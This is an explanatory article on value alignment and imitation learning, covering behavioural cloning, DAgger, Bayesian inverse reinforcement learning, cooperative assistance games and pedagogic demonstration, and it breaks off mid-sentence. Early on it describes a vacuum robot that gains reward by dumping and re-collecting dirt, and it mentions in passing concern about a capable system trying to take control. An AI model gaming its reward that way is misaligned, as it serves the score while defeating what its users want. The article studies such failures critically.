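# Value alignment and imitation learning: inferring what people want and copying what they do

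## What value alignment asks for, and how machines learn from human behaviour

Value alignment is the problem of designing AI systems whose behaviour serves human values, or at least does not violate them. Imitation learning is a group of methods for training a machine to do a task from recordings of someone doing it. The two subjects are connected because people find it hard to write down what they want, but their behaviour is evidence of it.

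In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early warning about badly written objectives. He wrote that anyone who uses a machine too fast to be stopped before its action is complete had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The danger combines a wrong purpose with no chance to interfere, and the owner could have survived the wrong purpose with a chance to stop production in time. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem of a wrong purpose with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched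 would turn to gold.

The standard modern example is a vacuum robot. Russell and Norvig (2010), in the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, imagine scoring it by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. The robot can maximise that score by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. If it earns a point each time it sucks up dirt, a robot that cleans two dirty rooms and stops earns two points, while one that alternates between dumping and sucking earns about 500 in a thousand steps. Russell and Norvig recommend rewarding the clean floor instead, perhaps with a penalty for noise and electricity use. This only fixes the faults the designer thinks of, which is why it is attractive to have the machine learn from people instead.

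### Aligned with what?

Researchers define value alignment by a weaker or a stronger standard. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, describe it as the search for methods that keep AI systems from violating human values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also want the system's actions to help maximise value for the humans around it, a standard that a vacuum robot clearly fails if it never leaves its dock, even though it roughly meets the weaker one.

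The two aims also require the robot to learn different things. To avoid doing wrong, it needs to learn that its owner would hate to lose the earring on the carpet. To maximise value, it needs to estimate fairly accurately how much she values a clean carpet relative to a quiet evening. The weaker aim of avoiding wrong isn't always easier, though, because a robot that hands out medicine may do wrong by doing nothing.

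The literature on value alignment uses its terms inconsistently. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that some gave no definitions and that the definitions in the rest were "diverse and often shallow". Many papers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. The review distinguishes them by treating values as general and abstract, goals as values applied to a particular context, and preferences as rankings of the available options. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reports a longer list from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguished instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets for alignment.

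A simple household request can show these differences. Suppose the owner of a small flat tells the robot to clean the kitchen an hour before guests arrive. Her instruction covers only the kitchen floor, but she probably intends the whole flat to be fit for visitors, including the hall. She may prefer speed to thoroughness this time. If she has asthma, it is in her interest for the robot to avoid blowing dust about, whether or not she mentions it. If she values privacy, that affects whether the robot should leave its camera on once the guests are in.

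"Intention" is the hardest of these to define. As Großmann points out, nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless someone specifies the meaning beforehand, almost any bad result can count as "unintended" afterwards. Researchers therefore need to state the target before they judge the machine, even if they reject Großmann's much larger thesis that alignment is unsolvable.

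Some of the disagreement is about what to align. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three conceptions in use. In the first, an aligned system reliably does the task its users or developers intend. In the second, the system as society actually uses it must not create or worsen undesirable trends. The third, and the oldest use of the phrase "AI alignment", concerns what a very capable future system optimises for and whether it would try to take control. These aims can conflict. For example, reducing a language model's false statements makes it more reliable, but someone worried about takeover may object to making a model more competent without specific countermeasures.

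In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that the usual definition of value alignment does not specify whose values count, and that a system can serve one group well at another's expense. For example, the vacuum robot's owner, its manufacturer and the downstairs neighbour may disagree about when it should run.

Most technical work sets these questions aside by representing what a person wants as a reward function, which scores states or actions. McKinlay and colleagues trace much of this practice to the influence of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. It lets researchers state problems exactly and prove things about them, but it does not settle which of Gabriel's targets the scores represent.

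### States, rewards and hidden facts

Suppose a vacuum robot cleans a flat with two rooms, A and B, and can move left, move right or suck. A *state* describes everything relevant at one moment: which room the robot is in and whether each room is dirty. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, the policy "suck if this room is dirty, otherwise go to the other one" gives one action probability 1 in every state. The *reward function* might give one point per clean room per time step.

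Rewards that arrive over time are added up using a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, keeping both rooms clean for ever is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + …, or 20. With γ = 0.5, it is worth only 4. The *value* of a policy is the average discounted total it earns. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. States, actions, rewards, discounting and the rule by which one state leads to the next together form a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

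If the door between the rooms is closed, the robot in A can no longer tell whether B is dirty, and the problem becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot has to keep a probability for each possibility, revise it as evidence comes in, and sometimes use a step to go and check B.

The owner's preferences can also be hidden from the robot. If it doesn't know whether she cares mainly about room A or room B, the eight states become sixteen, and no dust sensor can detect which room she cares about more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base their assistance game on this idea, with the human and robot sharing a reward function that only the human knows.

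### Copying what people do

In imitation learning, a machine learns from demonstrations, which are records of situations and the actions someone took in them, without access to the reward function. In *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) call whoever gives the demonstrations a "teacher" rather than the more usual "expert", because the method doesn't require expertise.

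The direct way to copy human behaviour is *behavioural cloning*. The designer collects pairs of situation and action, trains a model to predict the action from the situation, and lets the model act on its predictions. This is ordinary supervised learning, which is also used to train programs to label photographs, and it needs no reward function or simulator.

Unlike a photograph classifier's mistakes, a robot's mistakes change what it sees next. Suppose a cloned policy has a 1% chance of error at each step. The chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If errors did no further harm, the robot would average one mistake per 100-step run. But a wrong turn might take it under the sofa, where its owner never steered it, so no demonstration shows it how to get out. In the extreme case where the robot never recovers from any error, it spends an average of about 37 of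 the 100 steps off course.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the general result. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the copy's error rate in the situations that the demonstrator encounters. Then

total cost of the copy ≤ total cost of the demonstrator + T²ε.

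The square arises because the number of chances to make a mistake and the number of later steps it can affect both grow with the length of the task, and the bound multiplies them. In some problems the extra cost does grow this way, so a better proof cannot remove the square. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, equivalent to failing at every step of the run, so it guarantees nothing.

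Ross and colleagues also give a better bound, which holds if the error rate ε is measured in the situations that *the copy* reaches and if mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε. Bumping into a chair leg wastes only a step or two, so u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. Falling down the stairs ruins the rest of the run, so u is about as large as T and the bound grows with the square of T again. The bound is therefore no improvement when mistakes cannot be undone, and those mistakes matter most for safety.

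Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to get a low error rate in the situations the copy itself reaches. Like behavioural cloning, it starts by training a policy on the demonstrator's runs. The policy then acts, and the demonstrator labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken there. These labels are added to the old data, a new policy is trained on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the designer keeps the policy that does best on validation. In the sofa case, the owner could show the robot how to back out. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in *Super Tux Kart* and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*, though in the second game the demonstrator was a planning program, which doesn't tire of labelling as a person would.

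According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes it hard for a human to give useful corrections. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the person decide when to take over. They step in when the system enters an unsafe state and hand control back once it is safe. Plain DAgger also raises a safety concern, because the half-trained policy has to act and make mistakes before anyone can label them.

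*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss, which scores a policy by the log-probability it gave to the demonstrated actions. The paper bounds the chance that the copy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in the run, instead of adding up errors step by step. A run of T steps can lose at most T, so this loss grows in proportion to T, rather than to its square as in the classical analysis. In that setting, asking the demonstrator for more labels brings no general improvement.

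The result holds only if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, one set of parameters governs every time step, and the policies under consideration include the demonstrator's own. For demonstrators who act with some randomness, as people do, Foster and colleagues show that the square is unavoidable in general, although it can disappear when mistakes are recoverable.

Imitation can be even harder for robots because many of their actions, such as setting a steering angle, are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) describes apparently benign problems in which the imitator's error when performing the task is larger than its error on the demonstrator's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025)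 takes this as evidence that changing the learning procedure alone cannot solve the problem, and studies committing to several actions at once and gathering more varied demonstrations. These are worst cases and may not occur in practice. When Foster and colleagues cloned a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, the clone's performance relative to the demonstrator did not deteriorate as the task got longer. *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that a low imitation error does not guarantee success, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot will meet.

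### Inferring what people want

The other route is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which looks for the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Ng and Russell gave the first IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

Inferring the goal helps a robot adapt when circumstances change. If the owner moves the furniture, a cloned policy's learned route may now run into the bookcase, whereas a robot that has inferred "she wants the kitchen floor clean" can plan a new one. For this reason, Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward function the most succinct, robust and transferable description of a task. However, the robot should not adopt the person's reward as its own. In an example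 from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that watches someone in the morning and learns that they want coffee should fetch them coffee rather than want some itself.

To reason backwards from actions to wants, the machine needs an assumption about how wants produce actions. Assuming that people always choose the best action is too strict, since one slip would rule out the true reward function. The usual assumption is that people are *Boltzmann-rational*: they choose better actions more often, but not always. In a formula,

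P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b, and Q is calculated for the candidate reward function R. The parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come close to always choosing the best action.

Bayes' rule does the rest. The machine starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions under that candidate, and rescales so that the results sum to one:

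P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R).

The result is the machine's *belief* about what the person wants. Suppose the owner wants either the kitchen or the living room cleaned, and the robot starts out at 50% on each. It is in the hall, and she steers it by remote control, left for the kitchen or right for the living room. Say that going towards the room she wants has a Q of 2 and going the other way a Q of 1. With β = 1, she steers left with probability e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 if she wants the kitchen, and with probability 0.27 if she wants the living room. She steers left. The robot's probability for the kitchen rises from 50% to 0.73 × 0.5 / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5), which is 73%. If it comes back to the hall and she does the same again, the figure rises further, at a speed that depends on β:

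| Times she steers left | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 82% | 95% | 99.8% |

If she steers left once and then right once, the robot's belief returns to 50%. A method that assumed perfect choices could not explain both presses. The table also shows the effect of a wrong β. If the owner is careless with the remote, so the first column applies, but the designer has assumed the third, the robot is 98% sure after two presses when it should be only 73% sure.

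Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced this Bayesian version, used a distribution over reward functions because behaviour rarely contains enough information to identify just one. They also proved that the machine loses the least value on average if it behaves optimally for the mean of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. In tests on randomly generated problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm.

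The method has two drawbacks. The first is that it takes a lot of computation, because the machine must work out optimal behaviour under each of a great many candidate reward functions before it can score them. Brown and colleagues note that the method has therefore been limited to small problems and hand-made descriptions of the state. The second is that a policy that is best for the mean reward may still do badly under a reward function that has a 5% chance of being the true one, and the average alone does not show how badly.

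The assumptions about the person also matter. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to collect reward and follows a fixed policy, rather than, say, exploring. That assumption fails when an owner, trying to help, takes the robot on a slow detour to show it where the spare bags are kept.

Brown and colleagues call safe imitation learning closely related to value alignment, since both concern how a machine that learns from people can avoid acting against what they want. Suppose the vacuum robot is at the top of a staircase that its owner never took it near. If it was trained only to copy her actions, it has a record of what she did in other places but no way to judge whether an outcome is bad. If it has inferred a reward function, it can score the stairs, but the score may be wrong, and the robot will then pursue it as diligently as Russell and Norvig's robot pursues dirt.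 Safe imitation learning tries to provide some protection in such situations. SafeDAgger, for example, gives control to the demonstrator in states where it predicts that the policy's action would differ greatly from theirs. Other methods use the belief over reward functions to bound how far a policy might fall short. In 2020, Brown and colleagues observed that such work had received less attention than imitation itself.

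## The cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell et al. (2016)

The simplest plan for using inverse reinforcement learning in value alignment is to have a robot watch people, work out their reward function and then maximise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise two objections. The first, the coffee problem, is that the robot would adopt the person's wants as its own. In an interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, added that such a robot would copy the rest of the morning routine and wash its own face, when it should be making coffee while the person washes. This is easy to fix by giving the robot one permanent objective, to maximise the *person's* reward, and using observation only to improve its estimate of that reward.

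The other objection is harder to deal with. IRL assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching, and efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee doesn't open the cupboard with the backup supplies, or show what to do when the pot has been on the hot plate too long. If they wanted the robot to learn, they would explain these things. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make a few bad cups under guidance. Standard IRL doesn't allow any of this, because the robot only watches and the person ignores it.

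Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore model the situation as a game between two players on the same side, which they call *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). It is the simplest of what are now called assistance games.

### The rules

A CIRL game has seven ingredients:

- S, the set of world states, which both players can see.
- A^H and A^R, the actions available to the human and to the robot. The two sets can be different.
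- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, is the true one. It never changes, and only the human sees it.
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward, which is the same number for both players.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior probability of each starting state and reward parameter, which both players know.
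- γ, the discount factor.

The game starts with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. For a vacuum robot, θ might be how much its owner cares about one room compared with another. At every step, both players look at the state, choose their actions, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. The robot's policy can depend only on the states and actions so far, so it cannot infer θ from the rewards.

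The shared reward gives the owner a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though the rules give no points for either. Suppose showing the robot a dusty shelf takes time that lowers the reward by 1 point today, but knowing about the shelf lets the robot add 3 points tomorrow. With γ = 0.9, those 3 points are worth 2.7 today, so the owner gains 1.7 points overall by showing it the shelf. The robot has the same reason to use a step to ask a question if the answer will improve its later choices.

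CIRL differs from an earlier model by Fern and colleagues (2014), in which a robot also helps a person with a hidden goal. Their model treats the person as part of the environment, so it cannot represent the person's reason to teach the robot. CIRL also differs from the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer must design incentives for an employee with their own desires. The robot in CIRL has no competing desires, so anything it does against the human's interests comes from not knowing θ.

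The rules assume that the human knows θ from the start and that θ stays fixed. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that these assumptions are hard to satisfy together. θ could describe what would really be good for someone, which may be stable but which they probably don't know, or what they feel like today, which they may know but which changes. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, Chan (2026) looks back on a follow-up project that began from this problem. For example, people often can't tell whether they will like durian until they have tried it.

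*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) includes an example that shows how much this can matter. A woman doesn't yet know whether she prefers tea or coffee. She gets 1 point for a drink she likes and 0 for the other, and loses 0.1 points if she makes it herself. If the robot waits to see what she makes on the first day and then serves that every morning, she averages 0.5 points a day, because her first choice was a guess. Without the robot, she would soon find her favourite and get 0.9 points a day. The best robot makes her a drink on the first day, lets her choose on the second, when she knows what she likes, and serves her choice from then on.

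The prior can also cause problems. Filan points out in the interview that Bayesian inference can usually recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one that leaves out the true reward function.

### From two players to one planner

The best outcome in a CIRL game comes from an *optimal policy pair*, a policy for the human and a policy for the robot that together earn the most reward on average. Finding optimal policies for a team is extremely hard in general. Each member may have seen things that the others haven't, so each has to reason about what the others know and what they think everyone else knows. General algorithms take time that is doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

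CIRL is easier because the only private information is the human's θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for a single imaginary planner, called the coordinator, which sees every state and action but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a *decision rule*, which lists what to do for each possible θ. For example, the rule might be "go left if you care more about the kitchen, and right if you care more about the living room". The human follows the rule for her own θ. The coordinator sees her action and can rule out every θ for which the rule prescribed a different one.

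The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP. Its hidden state is the world state together with θ, so there are |S|·|Θ| hidden states. Theorem 1 of the paper is that such a POMDP exists for every CIRL game, and that for any pair of policies in the game, some coordinator policy earns the same total reward. In the proof, the coordinator can work out what any robot policy would do, since the robot has no private information, and it can write any human policy as a series of decision rules. Conversely, each player can work out the coordinator's instructions and follow them.

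It follows that the robot's belief about θ is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning it contains everything from the past that is useful for acting well. In a POMDP, the planner needs to remember only its current probabilities for the hidden states. Here the world state is visible, so θ is the only uncertain part, and the robot has seen everything the coordinator has seen. So there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot acts only on the current state and its belief, and the human acts on those two things and θ. The human can track the robot's belief because she has seen all its evidence.

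The reduction gives the coordinator a very large number of options to search, as Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. At every step, the coordinator has to choose one of |A^H|^|Θ| possible decision rules for the human and one of the robot's |A^R| actions. With three actions per player and ten possible values of θ, that makes 3¹⁰ × 3 = 177,147 options. Malik and colleagues shrink the search by using the fact that the human knows everything. Once a plan fixes how the robot will respond to each of her actions, their algorithm can calculate her best action for each θ directly instead of trying every rule, so the planner only has to choose among the robot's three actions. The same change lets the algorithm plan for a human who makes mistakes, whereas the original reduction gives the right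 robot policy only if she is perfectly rational.

Even then, POMDPs are hard to solve. Chan thinks that assistance games never caught on widely, mainly because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, but also because the formalism wasn't very fruitful conceptually. By 2022 the standard practice was to train a reward model on human preferences and then train a network to score well on it, with no human acting alongside the machine.

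The reduction also assumes that the two players coordinate in advance. The coordinator can draw conclusions from the human's action only because it knows which decision rule she is following. If she follows a different rule, the robot will draw the wrong conclusions, even from sensible behaviour. The optimal pair is therefore the best that the two could achieve if they agreed on both policies before she learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that computing the pair is not the same as solving the game, since nobody can program a person to follow a policy. They leave how two independent players reach an agreement to future work.

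### Learning from demonstrations as a special case

Most robots that learn from people first watch them and then work alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as a CIRL game with a *learning phase*, in which the human and the robot take turns acting, and a *deployment phase*, in which the robot acts alone.

In the deployment phase, the robot will get no more evidence about θ, so it must choose the best action given its current belief. By Theorem 2, it should act as if θ were the mean of that belief, which extends Ramachandran and Amir's result about the mean reward function. For example, suppose θ runs from 0 to 1 and the human's behaviour has convinced the robot that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with every value equally likely. The robot should then act as if θ were 1/6.

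In the learning phase, the robot's best policy depends on how the human behaves. If she is an expert who ignores the robot and takes the action with the highest immediate reward, the robot's *best response*, the policy that earns the most given her behaviour, is to infer which values of θ would explain her actions and then maximise reward for the mean θ, which is IRL. Other IRL methods are best responses to other assumptions about the human. For example, Ramachandran and Amir's version assumes an expert who ignores the robot but sometimes makes mistakes.

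Learning from demonstrations is therefore one way of playing an assistance game, and the usual methods are the right way for the robot to play if the human ignores it. The game also lets us ask whether she should ignore the robot, which we cannot ask within IRL.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answer this question with a small example in which a human and then a robot each take one turn making office supplies. The human can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The total reward is the sum of the rewards from the two turns, without discounting.

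The robot can't just copy the human's action here, because making exactly two staples isn't one of its options, so it has to infer something about θ.

An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if θ is above 0.5. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, when all her options are worth the same. If a robot that expects this behaviour sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. It then makes 90 staples, which are worth 67.5 at that mean, instead of 50 of each, which would be worth 50. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, instead of 90 of one kind, which would be worth 45.

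The human's small choice therefore determines a much larger one:

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total value | Total value if θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

Suppose that θ = 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so an expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

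The table also shows exactly when this sacrifice is worthwhile. She is indifferent between making two staples and making one of each when

92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

Solving 92θ = 51 gives the upper boundary, θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Her best policy is to make two staples when θ is below 41/92, two paperclips when it is above 51/92, and one of each in between. About 11% of possible preferences fall in this middle range, where an expert who ignored the robot would almost never make one of each.

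The limits depend on what she gives up by teaching the robot as well as what she gains. If she could tell the robot θ directly, it would make 50 of each whenever θ was between 4/9 and 5/9, a slightly wider range. At θ = 0.445, for example, 50 of each is worth 0.05 more to her than 90 staples, but she would give up 0.11 by demonstrating, so she lets the robot make the staples.

This proves Theorem 3, that in some games the human's best response to an IRL robot is not the expert behaviour the robot assumes. If π^E is the expert's policy and br(π) is the best response to π, then br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E. IRL is the robot's best response to an expert who ignores the robot, but in these games a person who knows that the robot uses IRL does better by behaving differently from that expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that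 teach well rather than demonstrations that earn the most reward, and they warn that wrong assumptions about users are a well-known cause of software bugs.

The theorem is only an existence result, and in this example the average benefit of teaching is tiny. Averaged over all values of θ, ignoring the robot earns 69 points and teaching it earns 69.27. A robot that knew θ from the start would raise the average to 69.28, so one well-chosen action gets nearly all the available benefit. When the robot sees the person choose one of each, it becomes certain that θ is exactly 0.5, which is false for nearly everyone who makes that choice. The robot still chooses correctly, because 50 of each is its best action for everyone in the middle range.

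However, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a game in which a robot can make it impossible for the human to get what she wants by assuming she is an expert who ignores it. The two players have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the human first. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. An expert who wants the side-only shape has to start at the side, while one who wants the other shape is equally likely to start with either block. Seeing a block at the side therefore raises the robot's probability for the side-only shape from b to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it takes her to be. If b is 20%, the probability rises to at most 33%, so the robot still bets on the other shape and puts its block on top. If she starts on top, the robot completes the other shape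 by adding a block at the side. If b is below a third, the human can't get the side-only shape wherever she starts.

The problem disappears if the robot expects her to take its reasoning into account. Someone who wanted the mixed shape could start on top without losing any reward, so a block at the side can unambiguously signal the side-only shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if every goal has its own signal that sacrifices no reward, one round of such reasoning, in which the human responds to the IRL robot and the robot responds to that human, is enough to reach an optimal pair of policies. The guarantee doesn't extend to games where signaling reduces the reward, as it does with the staples.

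### The navigation experiment

In the office-supply game it is possible to check every policy. For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an approximation, which works when the reward is a weighted sum of *features* of the state and θ is the list of weights. A route through the states then has a *feature count* for each feature, which is the total amount of that feature along the way. An IRL robot of this kind tries to match the feature counts it saw in the demonstration. A good teacher should therefore choose a route whose counts resemble those the robot would expect, on average, from someone with her θ. In a formula, she picks the route τ that maximises

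φ(τ)·θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) stands for the feature counts of the route and φ_θ for the expected ones. The first term is the reward she collects on the way. The second is a penalty for a misleading demonstration, and η sets how much weight she gives to teaching.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this instructive demonstration with an expert one on a grid. A simulated human steers the robot from the middle of the grid for the first half of the run, and then the robot starts from a random square and acts alone for the second half. Each feature is strongest at one point of the grid and fades with distance, and each weight lies between −1 and 1. They drew 500 random sets of weights and tested both kinds of demonstration on each, once with three features and once with ten.

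In an example map with two areas of high reward, the expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where the best place is. The instructive demonstration goes through both areas, and the robot's estimate of the reward is much closer to the true reward. The better estimate is useful in deployment because the robot may start far from the best place.

The main measure was *regret*, the reward that the robot loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages:

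| | Expert demonstration | Instructive demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, 3 features | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Regret, 10 features | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Error in the estimated rewards, 3 features | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| Error in the estimated rewards, 10 features | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Teaching removes nearly all the regret with three features and about three-quarters with ten, although with ten the robot's estimate of the rewards is hardly more accurate than before. A single route apparently conveys enough for the robot to act fairly well, even though it can't convey ten weights.

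A second experiment varied how rational the robot expects the human to be, using a parameter λ that plays the same role as β in the Boltzmann model. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise. If it expects random behaviour, it learns nothing from her actions. If it expects perfect behaviour, it can't distinguish between the many values of θ that lead to the same best route. If it allows for some noise, small differences between routes become informative.

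No people took part in either experiment. The simulated teacher knows θ exactly, knows which learning algorithm the robot uses and can calculate the expected feature counts. The results therefore show how much an IRL robot could gain from a very good teacher, but not whether real people teach this way.

### When the two have no agreed code

Hadfield-Menell proves that players who adapt to each other without an agreement, until neither has a reason to change, can end up with a poor result. In his counterexample, the human demonstrates on a map that has no lava and two equally good routes. The robot later has to choose between a map with lava and one without. Half of all humans like lava, and the other half dislike it equally strongly.

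If the human picks a route at random, the robot learns nothing about whether she likes lava and has to guess. As long as the robot ignores her choice of route, she has no reason to choose differently, so neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. They would both do better with a code in which one route means "I like lava" and the other means "I don't". But the opposite code works just as well, and if each player adopts a different one, the robot will choose lava exactly when she dislikes it.

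Hadfield-Menell described the general trade-off to Filan. Plain demonstration conveys a limited amount of information, but it relies only on people more or less doing what they want, and their small mistakes tend to do limited damage. A private code can convey almost anything, but if the robot misreads it, there is no limit to how badly the robot may behave. Someone also has to get the code right, which he called a "preference specification specification problem". Teaching in the office-supply game is safer than a pure code because every lesson is also a piece of useful work, and the robot would respond in the same way to someone who wasn't trying to teach.

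*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) made progress on how the human and the assistant can reach agreement through repetition. The two play T rounds. The human's preference may differ from round to round, and the assistant sees her action and the resulting reward but never the preference itself. The paper gives efficient learning algorithms for both players that earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two share a suitable code from the start, the total shortfall grows only as about the square root of T.

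Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share higher than 63% unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge class of problems thought to have none. The limit comes from the exponential number of possible policy pairs rather than from poor coordination, and it applies even when a single planner controls both players. The players can coordinate because the human's algorithm rarely changes her policy, which gives the assistant time to catch up. But she has to follow that prescribed algorithm, which means calculating in each round what a central planner would have chosen given all her past preferences, and then acting on it.

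## Fisac et al. (2020): people who teach and robots that expect it

The POMDP solution to the assistance game finds the best that a human and a robot can do together, assuming that the human always picks the best action and that the two agreed on their policies before the game began. A household robot can't rely on either assumption, because its owner will sometimes press the wrong button and won't have agreed beforehand on what a pause or a detour means. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) looked for a solution that suits real people better, using psychological research on how people teach. Their paper, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, appeared as a book chapter in 2020.

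People do behave differently when someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) describes two online experiments that first appeared in 2016. In one, 59 people walked to one of three goals on a small grid. Some only had to get there, while others had to show a partner which goal was the right one. Arriving would have revealed the goal whichever route they took, but the people who were showing still took the more revealing route 1.8 times out of 3 on average, against about once out of 3 for the rest. In the other experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, where some colours were safe and others lost them 2 points. People who were only doing the task took short routes, while those who were showing it wandered over several safe colours, sometimes in loops. An ordinary IRL algorithm learned more from the routes of those who were showing.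 However, they thought they were helping another person, and they might not make the same effort for a robot.

Listeners take a speaker's purpose into account. If a host hears that some of the guests have arrived, she concludes that others haven't, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic. Fisac and colleagues pair a *pedagogic* human, who considers what her actions will reveal, with a *pragmatic* robot, which assumes she does this when it interprets her actions.

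### A choice rule that includes the robot's belief

In each turn the robot moves first, and the human sees its move before she chooses hers. Fisac and colleagues justify this order by noting that people can usually predict a robot's action from the way it starts. The human then follows the Boltzmann rule, choosing better actions more often:

P(a^H | s, b, a^R, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ)).

Unlike in ordinary IRL, Q here is the long-run reward of the whole team, and it depends on b, the robot's current belief about θ. An action that improves the robot's belief raises the team's later reward, so it has a higher Q. The human therefore teaches when teaching is worthwhile and otherwise works on the task. In the psychological model that Fisac and colleagues adapted, by contrast, the teacher aims only to improve the learner's belief.

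After seeing her action, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, with her choice rule as the likelihood:

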